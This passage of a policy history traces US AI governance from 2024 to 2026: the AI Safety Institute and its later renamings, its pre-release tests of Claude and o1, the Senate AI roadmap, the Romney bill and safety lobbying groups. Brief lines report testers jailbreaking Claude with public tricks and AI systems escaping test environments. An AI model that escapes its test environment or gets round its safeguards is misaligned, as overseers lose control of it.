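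The story's only named expert, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, had a more mixed view. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that the order required, and thought the fast hiring deserved praise. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be uneasy, since they were used to measuring things that exist and the institute wanted tests for what he called "hypothetical risks". This disagreement about method seems more believable than a revolt, and it would have arisen whoever got the job.

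### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute got its first models through voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the end of August 2024. The companies would give its staff access to major new models before and after release, and would work with them on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute would also give the companies feedback, working closely with its British counterpart.

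For the safety groups, the agreements improved on the executive order by letting government testers use the models themselves. They were otherwise weaker, because they relied on the companies' continued goodwill and did not oblige the companies to act on the testers' findings.

The American and British institutes tested two models together that autumn, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

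| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Test report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Subjects tested | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development |
| Cyber challenges solved, out of 40 | 13 | 18 |
| Best comparison model on the same 40 | 14 | 14 |

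The cyber figures come from the American half of the testing. Each challenge was a puzzle from a public hacking competition, in which the model had to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. Claude did about as well as the best model then available. OpenAI's o1 did clearly better, and solved three code-breaking puzzles that none of the comparison models had solved. With only forty puzzles, Claude's one-puzzle gap is not meaningful, but an improvement from 14 to 18 puzzles solved within a few months was worth an official's attention.

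The most awkward finding was that testers, using tricks anyone could find online, routinely got Claude to answer dangerous requests that its safety training should have made it refuse. This weakness was common at the time, and Claude was not unusually bad, but the public read about it four weeks after the model went on sale.

Neither report set a score above which a model would be too dangerous to release, and the testers had only a short time to work. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic or OpenAI changed anything because of the tests, or would have delayed a release if the results had been worse. Both companies were also running similar tests of their own. The tests gave the government a baseline and some practice, but no power to block a release.

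In November the institute also brought its foreign counterparts together in San Francisco to compare methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits the institute with founding their international network, which still exists. Both the network and the institute have since dropped "safety" from their names.

### The failed attempt to make it permanent

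An office that a cabinet secretary has set up can be shut by the next one. The institute's supporters therefore spent much of 2024 trying to get Congress to authorise it, which would give it a legal basis and a list of functions. (Authorising an office does not pay for it. Congress provides the money separately, in its annual spending bills.)

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July. In September the House Science Committee approved its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. His bill would have authorised $10 million and renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so the word "safety" was already a problem for some of its supporters. Neither bill would have let the institute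 force a company to hand over a model.

In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Congress to authorise the institute in law before the end of the year. The organisers were Americans for Responsible Innovation, a new advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. On paper, this was an ideal result for the quiet strategy, because the request was modest and had support from members of both parties and from the industry it would affect.

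Congress still passed neither bill. Bills like these usually pass as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left the proposal out of the version that passed in December. A large year-end spending package could also have carried it, but that package fell apart the same month after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and Congress replaced it with a much shorter one. Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill had reached the floor, so there is no roll-call record of who opposed them.

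The election is the most likely reason Congress did not act. Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers, and had little reason to make a Biden creation permanent a few weeks before taking over. Ted Cruz, a critic of NIST's safety standards, was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. An earlier vote might have gone better, though the House committee did not approve its bill until eight weeks before the election. Congress also faced no penalty for doing nothing. The companies were willing to sign a letter, but they already had the access they wanted, and hardly any voters had heard of the institute.

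### How the Trump administration changed it

The institute stayed open when Trump took office in January 2025. Kelly left in February. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ExecutiveGov quoted him as promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never issued a mandatory standard.

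The centre remained inside NIST and kept similar responsibilities. According to SSTI, which covers science and innovation policy, the centre would now be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. It would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and help them with voluntary standards.

The larger change was in the centre's priorities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its five focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. None mentioned catastrophic risk. The work on weapons continued under the heading of national security, but there was no obvious place for work on losing control of an AI system, the danger Christiano had spent his career on.

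The next month the administration nearly put a safety researcher in charge. Collin Burns, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI and then Anthropic, spent about four days at the centre. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce chose another director while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, but only the second explains why he left so quickly. Burns seems to have lost the job because of a background similar to the one that had helped Christiano get a senior job in 2024.

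His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

### What the centre publishes

During Fall's short tenure, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which expanded pre-release testing from two developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Commerce soon removed the details of the three new agreements from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

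In June, reports emerged that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre continue. Budd (2026) praised the centre's experts, especially valued its reports about weaknesses in Chinese models, and argued that open findings help other researchers. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such work (Khanna, 2026).

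The centre was still publishing some research in 2026, although by November the Associated Press was reporting, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the centre's output includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027. The centre and the British institute jointly produced the July assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, so that partnership had survived too. They found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

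Since the institute was renamed in 2025, every model named in NIST's list of its assessments has been Chinese. The first two reports, on Claude and o1, made unflattering findings about American products public. An administration that wants those products to beat China's has an obvious reason to prefer that such findings stay private. There is also a respectable argument for secrecy, since a detailed account of how well a model can hack may help people who want to use it for hacking. But the 2024 reports published the models' scores without including instructions that would help such people.

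### Its powers and its masters in late 2026

At the end of September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On the same occasion, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a safety pact that TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) describes as "morally binding", with no penalty for breaking it. Companies could apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, and the pact did not make it harder for them to avoid the government's own testers.

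NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its duties also include protecting American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

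The most important tests are now classified. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency design the cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that NIST publish the rules for choosing which companies get early access, and that independent research centres check the tests themselves. Neither proposal would make the centre the government's main tester again.

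The White House has also been taking closer control of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts also rely on anonymous sources, but they deserve more trust than the 2024 story of a revolt because they come from separate reporters, agree with each other, and include a source who was defending the move.

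Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to suit the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. It still gets about $10 million a year, the same as its 2024 ceiling. The Associated Press puts that at roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Some of the original work continues. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of the dangers AI models pose in chemistry, the first from a partnership with the centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. NIST's list also includes new advice on handling incidents while a model is being trained or tested. After a year in which several AI systems escaped their test environments, concern about losing control may be returning, now as a "demonstrable" risk.

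### Whether a statute would have saved more

The institute lasted much longer than the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order, probably because the requirements burdened companies and the institute did not. Neither had its own statute, so that can't explain the difference. Developers liked having one friendly contact in government, and the new administration found the institute's testers useful for exposing the weaknesses of Chinese models. An office with the power to block releases would have had more opponents in January 2025.

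This gives Levin's ratchet argument some support. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington in April 2026, Commerce already had an office with experienced testers and two working agreements, and the office signed three more companies within a month. Commerce probably could not have done that from nothing. But officials were still badly unprepared. IFP, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, points out that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The institute was created to give early warning of that kind of model. IFP recommends building up the centre, which nobody had done in the previous two years.

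The 2024 bills would have fixed less than their supporters hoped. Even with a statute, the president's officials could have replaced the director, moved staff or given the classified work to the National Security Agency. Obernolte's first bill would have authorised no more money than the institute was already getting. A legal duty to publish test results might have made a real difference, because Budd and Khanna could then have cited a law instead of writing letters, but it would also have made it harder to win the companies' support for the bill.

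In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Republican-led committee was trying to make permanent an office that Biden's commerce secretary had founded, and it is hard to imagine the same members voting to create one. Obernolte's new bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Kratsios had also told the committee the centre would benefit from more resources.

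Congress had still not passed such a law by early December. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would establish the centre in statute, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Safety groups that in 2024 had asked only for a permanent office might therefore have to decide whether to give up state laws to get one.

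## The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024

In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader until January 2025, called for an "all-hands-on-deck effort" on AI. His aims were much broader than those of the failed bills to make the US AI Safety Institute, a small office, permanent. He formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators gave people worried about catastrophic risk some of the best access to the Senate they had ever had, but the 31-page report they published in May 2024 was not binding.

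### The nine closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast, so he held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 on subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security. Miller (2023) followed them in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The public could not attend, but the guest lists and many written statements were published. The four senators moderated, and their colleagues and staff could listen.

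More than 150 experts took part in the nine forums. The first brought together the heads of Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk, union leaders and civil rights groups. People from the AI safety world were a small minority throughout the series. Max Tegmark represented the Future of Life Institute at the forum on innovation, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also attended. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) contains five policy recommendations for the senators. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, sent a researcher to each of the last two forums. RAND, Open Philanthropy and the Center for AI Safety are on none of the guest lists.

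Long-term risk was the subject of one forum, a two-hour session on 6 December called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.) Congressional staff helped fill the room, but apart from the hosts only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any of it. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that human-level AI ends in disaster. One participant called this "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Answers varied widely, and some participants declined to give one.

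Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that the participants who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. The session was closed, so outsiders cannot check whether this is true, and Russell was not neutral himself.

The most demanding proposals came from Russell and two others. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wanted governments to treat the most powerful models like new drugs, which a company must show to be safe before selling them. A regulator could stop a model's development and would hold an off-switch. Bengio also directed the senators to testimony published by RAND and a list of policy ideas from Open Philanthropy, so the forum received both organisations' work although none of their staff attended.

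Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, put the same burden of proof on developers, who would at minimum have to prove that a system would not copy itself or break into other computers. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, went furthest, asking for an office that could license frontier development, a registry of advanced chips, and a coalition of countries that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. He also suggested smaller steps, including more money for NIST to test models and for the Commerce Department to enforce export controls.

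Other participants thought the whole subject was overblown. Casado (2023), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* of a "loud chorus" predicting the end of humanity with little or no data. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Miller that she considered the danger comparable to other hypothetical ones, and suggested learning from the old worry that a particle accelerator might create a black hole. A third group wanted to deal with discrimination and disinformation first, partly because these might grow into something worse.

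In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed. He seemed to have an answer by the end of the session, when he said "We must create and enforce guardrails" and called alignment research key to reducing existential risk (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). Staff may well have drafted both statements beforehand, so they are weak evidence that the forum changed his mind, but they set a standard for judging the roadmap he published five months later.

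### What the senators wrote about catastrophic risk

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios". After that, the words "catastrophic" and "existential" appear only in an appendix, in the summary of the December forum, which the senators had renamed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The senators did not discuss how humans might lose control of an AI system or mention alignment research by name. KPBS (2024) listed mitigating "potential long-term risk scenarios" among the main proposals, but that phrase does not appear in the roadmap.

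The relevant proposals are spread over three chapters. The senators "encouraged" all of them, so the important verb in each proposal is the one after "encouraged."

| Subject | Who should act | What the senators encouraged them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | AI companies | "Perform detailed testing", and not release systems "that cannot meet industry standards" |
| Government rules on risk | Senate committees | "Consider" a system based on what models can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks |
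| Compulsory tests before release | Senate committees | "Develop an analytical framework" for deciding when to require them |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI | Senate committees | "Better define" it, "characterize" its likelihood and risks, then "develop an appropriate policy framework" |
| Biological and other weapons of mass destruction | Senate committees | "Consider the recommendations" of two national commissions |
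| Exports of powerful models | Senate committees | "Develop a framework for determining when, or if," to control them |
| Research money | The executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee | Reach "at least $32 billion per year" for non-defence AI "as soon as possible" |

Parts of the roadmap were stronger than its wording suggests. The senators wrote that AI could increase the danger from bioweapons, and they supported emergency defence funding to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also raised the possibility of classifying a very dangerous model the way the government classifies nuclear secrets. The paragraph on AGI, however, is in the national security chapter, just before one on using AI to manage space debris.

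The $32 billion figure was far more definite. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed it in 2021, when it would have doubled the government's research spending, according to FedScoop. The commission wanted $8 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 onwards. The senators said everyone at the innovation forum supported at least these amounts. That would include Tegmark, whose institute had called for a pause seven months earlier.

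### Why "consider" is weaker than a bill

The roadmap did not specify, as a bill would, who must do something, by what date, and what happens if they don't. If Congress had passed it word for word, AI companies would have had no new duties. Every item still needed a committee to take it up, write the text and vote on it. A committee could have done everything the senators asked by considering a system of rules and then rejecting it.

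The roadmap's funding request was more concrete than its other proposals, and the gap was clearest on safety. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the main items into funding, new legislation and further study. The only new legislation it lists under the chapter on AI risks is for research and development. The funding proposal was also only a request, but it gave a figure, $32 billion, and went to the committee that could put it in a spending bill.

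The roadmap used soft verbs because the working group was not a committee and could not send a bill to the floor, and committee chairs dislike being told what to write. In December 2023, Rounds told reporters that the group was looking at "five or six" bills but would not name them. He said committees would be less willing to accept the ideas if the four senators claimed ownership. Schumer later gave much the same defence. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports him saying that the roadmap was meant to inform committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. This defence is fair for the other three senators, but Schumer, as majority leader, largely decided which bills got a vote and could have promised floor time for a particular safety measure.

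The senators' roadmap included none of the large proposals from the December forum, such as a licensing office, a chip registry or a burden of proof on developers. Bourgon's smaller requests did better. The roadmap supports funding for testing at NIST, including the US AI Safety Institute, and for the bureau that enforces export controls. Both agencies already wanted the money and had many other supporters, so this is weak evidence of MIRI's influence. It does fit the view that Congress will consider a modest request from people whose main idea it does not take up.

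### How each camp reacted

Industry welcomed the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised the senators for avoiding "AI scaremongering" and any call for a single federal AI regulator. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), which includes both reactions, found civil society's response "almost uniformly negative".

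Civil rights and consumer groups were angry about how the roadmap treated the harms AI already causes. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the example of tenant-screening software that confuses people with similar names, and said the senators had only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about bias. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) called the document a roadmap for developing AI rather than regulating it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, considered the nine forums a stalling tactic that had used up the momentum for regulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had also criticised Horizon, wondered whether the senators had used ChatGPT.

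The safety groups had a narrower complaint. Jason Green-Lowe wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap "has no destination". After a year of listening, Senate leaders had not drafted any legislation, while his own small group had already published a model bill. The Future of Life Institute worried that leaving the details to committees would delay a law until it was too late to help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, remarked in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that the senators had always spent relatively little time on existential risks.

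The two camps agreed more than they seemed to notice. Kak and West wanted rules requiring companies to demonstrate that their products were safe before releasing them, which is almost exactly what Russell and Bengio had asked for in December. Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute, sat in the same forum as Russell. She dismissed the result as a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to "consider" or "explore", a criticism Green-Lowe could also have made. The critics of Horizon had feared that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms, but the roadmap used tentative language for both and gave a specific figure for research funding.

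Defenders saw the roadmap as a realistic base to build on. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* described it as carefully balanced. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had several criticisms but valued the forums for educating senators, who he expected would make fewer mistakes later. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier that she liked the focus on what particular systems can do rather than on how much computing power they use. But Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought the roadmap said too much about catastrophe, and he objected to its ideas on export controls and nuclear-style secrecy as responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

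### The lobbying against safety rules

Politico had exposed the network around Horizon in the autumn of 2023. In the spring of 2024 it reported on a rival network, which was campaigning in loose coordination against strict safety rules. IBM and Meta led the campaign, and Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were also involved. They argued that AI was much more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

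Meta and IBM had a particular reason to dislike licensing, because they released "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so a regulator worried about misuse would have to stop it before release. Bengio had told the senators that a regulator, not a chief executive, should decide whether to open up a powerful model. Russell wanted every downloaded copy to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down, which would have made open release close to impossible. Supporters of open models replied that they spread the technology beyond a few giant companies, and that if Americans stopped offering them, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones. But Chinese companies can download American open models too, which weakens the argument about China.

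Politico credited the campaign with making important legislators back away from their earlier worries. Its best example was Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who had signed the extinction statement. In 2023 Lieu said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he co-chaired the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on the models. "Okay, maybe we should be scared", he told Politico, but he would need to know what harm a law was meant to prevent. The other co-chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots". Todd Young, whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, thought people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned more about the models.

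The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but other explanations are possible. Lieu's question was reasonable, and the statement he had signed did not answer it. Rounds was already saying in December 2023 that regulation could "chase AI development to our adversaries", so some senators did not need lobbyists to tell them about China. Lobbyists quoted by ABC News cited the lack of legislation as proof of their success, but Congress passes few technology laws even when nobody is lobbying against them.

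The industry had more people. OpenSecrets found that the number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled to 460 in 2023. ABC News reported 462 for 2024, while *AI Lobby Expands* reported more than 550 in the first half of that year alone, also from OpenSecrets. The two may have taken their numbers at different times, since the count rises as disclosure forms arrive. These counts include organisations on every side, among them the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* found that the number of individual lobbyists working to influence the White House on AI rose from 323 at the start of 2023 to 921 at the end.

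The sums are harder to interpret. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reported that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying, but nobody knows how much of that concerned AI. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) has better evidence of the change. Andreessen Horowitz's spending rose from $950,000 in 2023 to $1.7 million in 2024, and OpenAI's rose from $260,000 to $1.7 million in its second year of lobbying.

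Much of the industry's work in Congress resembled the safety groups' own. Craig Albright, whose trade group represents Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the Associated Press that educating members was "the primary thing that we do" and that Congress was "an open door". Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said the constant theme was not to copy the European Union, which had just passed a broad AI law. Tegmark compared the academics' position to explaining something to a neighbour in the front row of a heavy metal concert. If quiet education could influence Congress, the companies could use it too, and they had more staff and had products to demonstrate.

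### The Romney framework and bill

Four senators did propose binding rules. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent Schumer's working group a framework that dealt only with extreme risks. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes federal oversight of the hardware, training and release of the largest future models. An agency or coordinating body would require developers to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

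The working group did not mention this framework in its roadmap, which came out two days before Romney's deadline for public comments. Even MIRI, the group best known for radical demands, did some patient inside work by sending comments on the last day (MIRI, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024).

The framework became a bill on 19 December 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. Unlike the roadmap, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is written in legislative language. Under the bill, the commerce secretary "shall establish" an AI Safety Review Office within 180 days, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would cover models and data centres above the computing thresholds in Biden's executive order.

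*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, describes a bill that would have required developers to give their models a "take-home test" for extreme risks, designed by the oversight office the bill proposed. Officials would then have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards before its release. The bill would also have required large data centres to report their owners and locations, and cloud companies to check their foreign customers. Developers who broke the rules would have faced penalties.

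This was much closer to what RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended in September 2023 than the executive order was. The bill's findings cite the hearing at which Alstott testified, though they don't name a witness. It is probably the best documented case of a safety researcher's ideas getting into a federal bill that year.

The sponsors had also made the bill easier for Republicans and industry to accept. It included a "presumption of approval", so officials would have needed a reason to reject a model. Bengio and Russell had wanted the opposite presumption. The bill did not require developers to test for loss of control, although the office could have studied "unforeseen" risks. In April Romney had spoken of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large". The December announcement repeated the sentence without the reference to humanity.

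Safety groups welcomed the bill anyway. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier systems. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that it built a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress. But the sponsors had introduced it in the last two weeks of the outgoing Congress, too late for any committee to consider it, and Romney was about to retire. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as "now defunct".

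### What became of the roadmap

Schumer followed up at first. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, on the day of the release, he supported three bipartisan bills on AI in elections that the Rules Committee was taking up that day. He then met with the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The Rules Committee approved the election bills, but none became law. Congress also did not provide the $32 billion or authorise the US AI Safety Institute. The Democrats lost their Senate majority in the November election, and Schumer lost control of the floor.

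A few items fared better. The senators had supported considering a law on sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-made fakes. Victims spoke in public, the first lady campaigned for the law, and hardly anyone opposed it. The roadmap had also asked committees to explore a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about threats, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for one. A 90-day review like the one in Romney's bill appeared briefly in the May 2026 draft of Trump's order on frontier models, though there is no evidence that officials took the number from Romney.

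The next Congress's fights over AI were mostly about whether to stop states from regulating it. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*. Trump sought a similar result by executive order in December 2025, as Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* notes. In 2026, after the industry itself had warned about the dangers of its newest models, press reports collected on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* page still described neither party as having a legislative plan.

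Lieu was by then assembling a broad AI bill from proposals with bipartisan support, including disclosure rules. *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him as saying in July that he was "still freaked out by AI", which had advanced much faster than he had thought possible. He also said he could not name one law with guardrails on AI that House Republican leaders had passed that term. He had apparently forgotten the Take It Down Act, but they had passed no such law on frontier models.

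## The Center for AI Policy and the new lobbying groups

Congress passed no law on frontier models, though the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied full-time for one from late 2023 until the middle of 2025. CAIP, a Washington nonprofit with an average of about six staff, wanted binding safety rules. Like other safety groups, it worked mostly in private meetings. Groups that worked quietly in 2024 were often vague about their purpose, but CAIP told congressional staff plainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and showed them the bill it wanted.

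### From advice to registered lobbying

A group whose staff ask legislators to support particular bills must register as a lobbying organisation once the work passes certain limits, which in 2023 were a fifth of one employee's working time and $14,000 a quarter. CAIP and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund registered in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 that quarter.

Registering let both groups name the laws they wanted but also made them easier to attack. Borderlon reported that CAIP was asking Congress to make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for "high-risk" systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. The article linked the two groups' money to Open Philanthropy and to Lightspeed Grants, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. Its headline called them "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires". On 6 March 2024, Schonauer (2024) repeated the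 label in *Trending*, for readers of a photography newsletter.

That same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) launched with a much less alarming message. Its founders were Brad Carson, a former congressman and senior defence official, and Eric Gastfriend, who had started a health technology company. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) promised to work for policies that "safeguard the public while fostering innovation". According to Axios, the group wanted to adapt safety rules that already worked in other risky industries, and did not speak for either party or any company. Its entry in the U.S. Senate lobbying records is dated five days after the launch.

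| | CAIP | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began lobbying | Late 2023 | Late 2023 | March 2024 |
| Known backers | Funds linked to Jaan Tallinn | Funds linked to Jaan Tallinn, among others | Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network, its own founders |
| Main requests | Compulsory audits, with power to block a model | By 2025, chip security and stronger export control enforcement | A wide range, from present harms to biological weapons |
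| Talk of extinction | Open, and the stated reason for its work | Open at the parent organisation; the fund leans on national security | Occasional |

Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it runs independently of its donors. Its ten principles for AI policy include "maintaining America's lead" and "regulating according to risk", but none mentions extinction or catastrophe. In December 2024, however, ARI welcomed Mitt Romney's bill as a way to reduce "existential risks". Even so, a congressional aide could work with ARI for months without having to form a view on whether AI might kill everyone, which was much harder to do with CAIP.

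CAIP lobbied only through its own staff, but a government relations specialist who commented on CAIP's later troubles recalled that in 2024 several lobbyists at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Action Fund. Lobbying firms often have clients with different aims, and the specialist did not allege a conflict of interest, but the overlap suggests that safety groups and AI companies were less clearly opposed than either side's publicity implied. CAIP was fairly polite about the industry. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, it called companies a valuable partner in keeping rules from becoming needlessly burdensome, but objected that big technology firms were lobbying against mandatory safeguards of any kind.

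### The law CAIP wanted

CAIP published a model bill in April 2024 and a revised version a year later. The group's director, Green-Lowe, had been a product safety litigator, and the bill treats a frontier model rather like a dangerous product.

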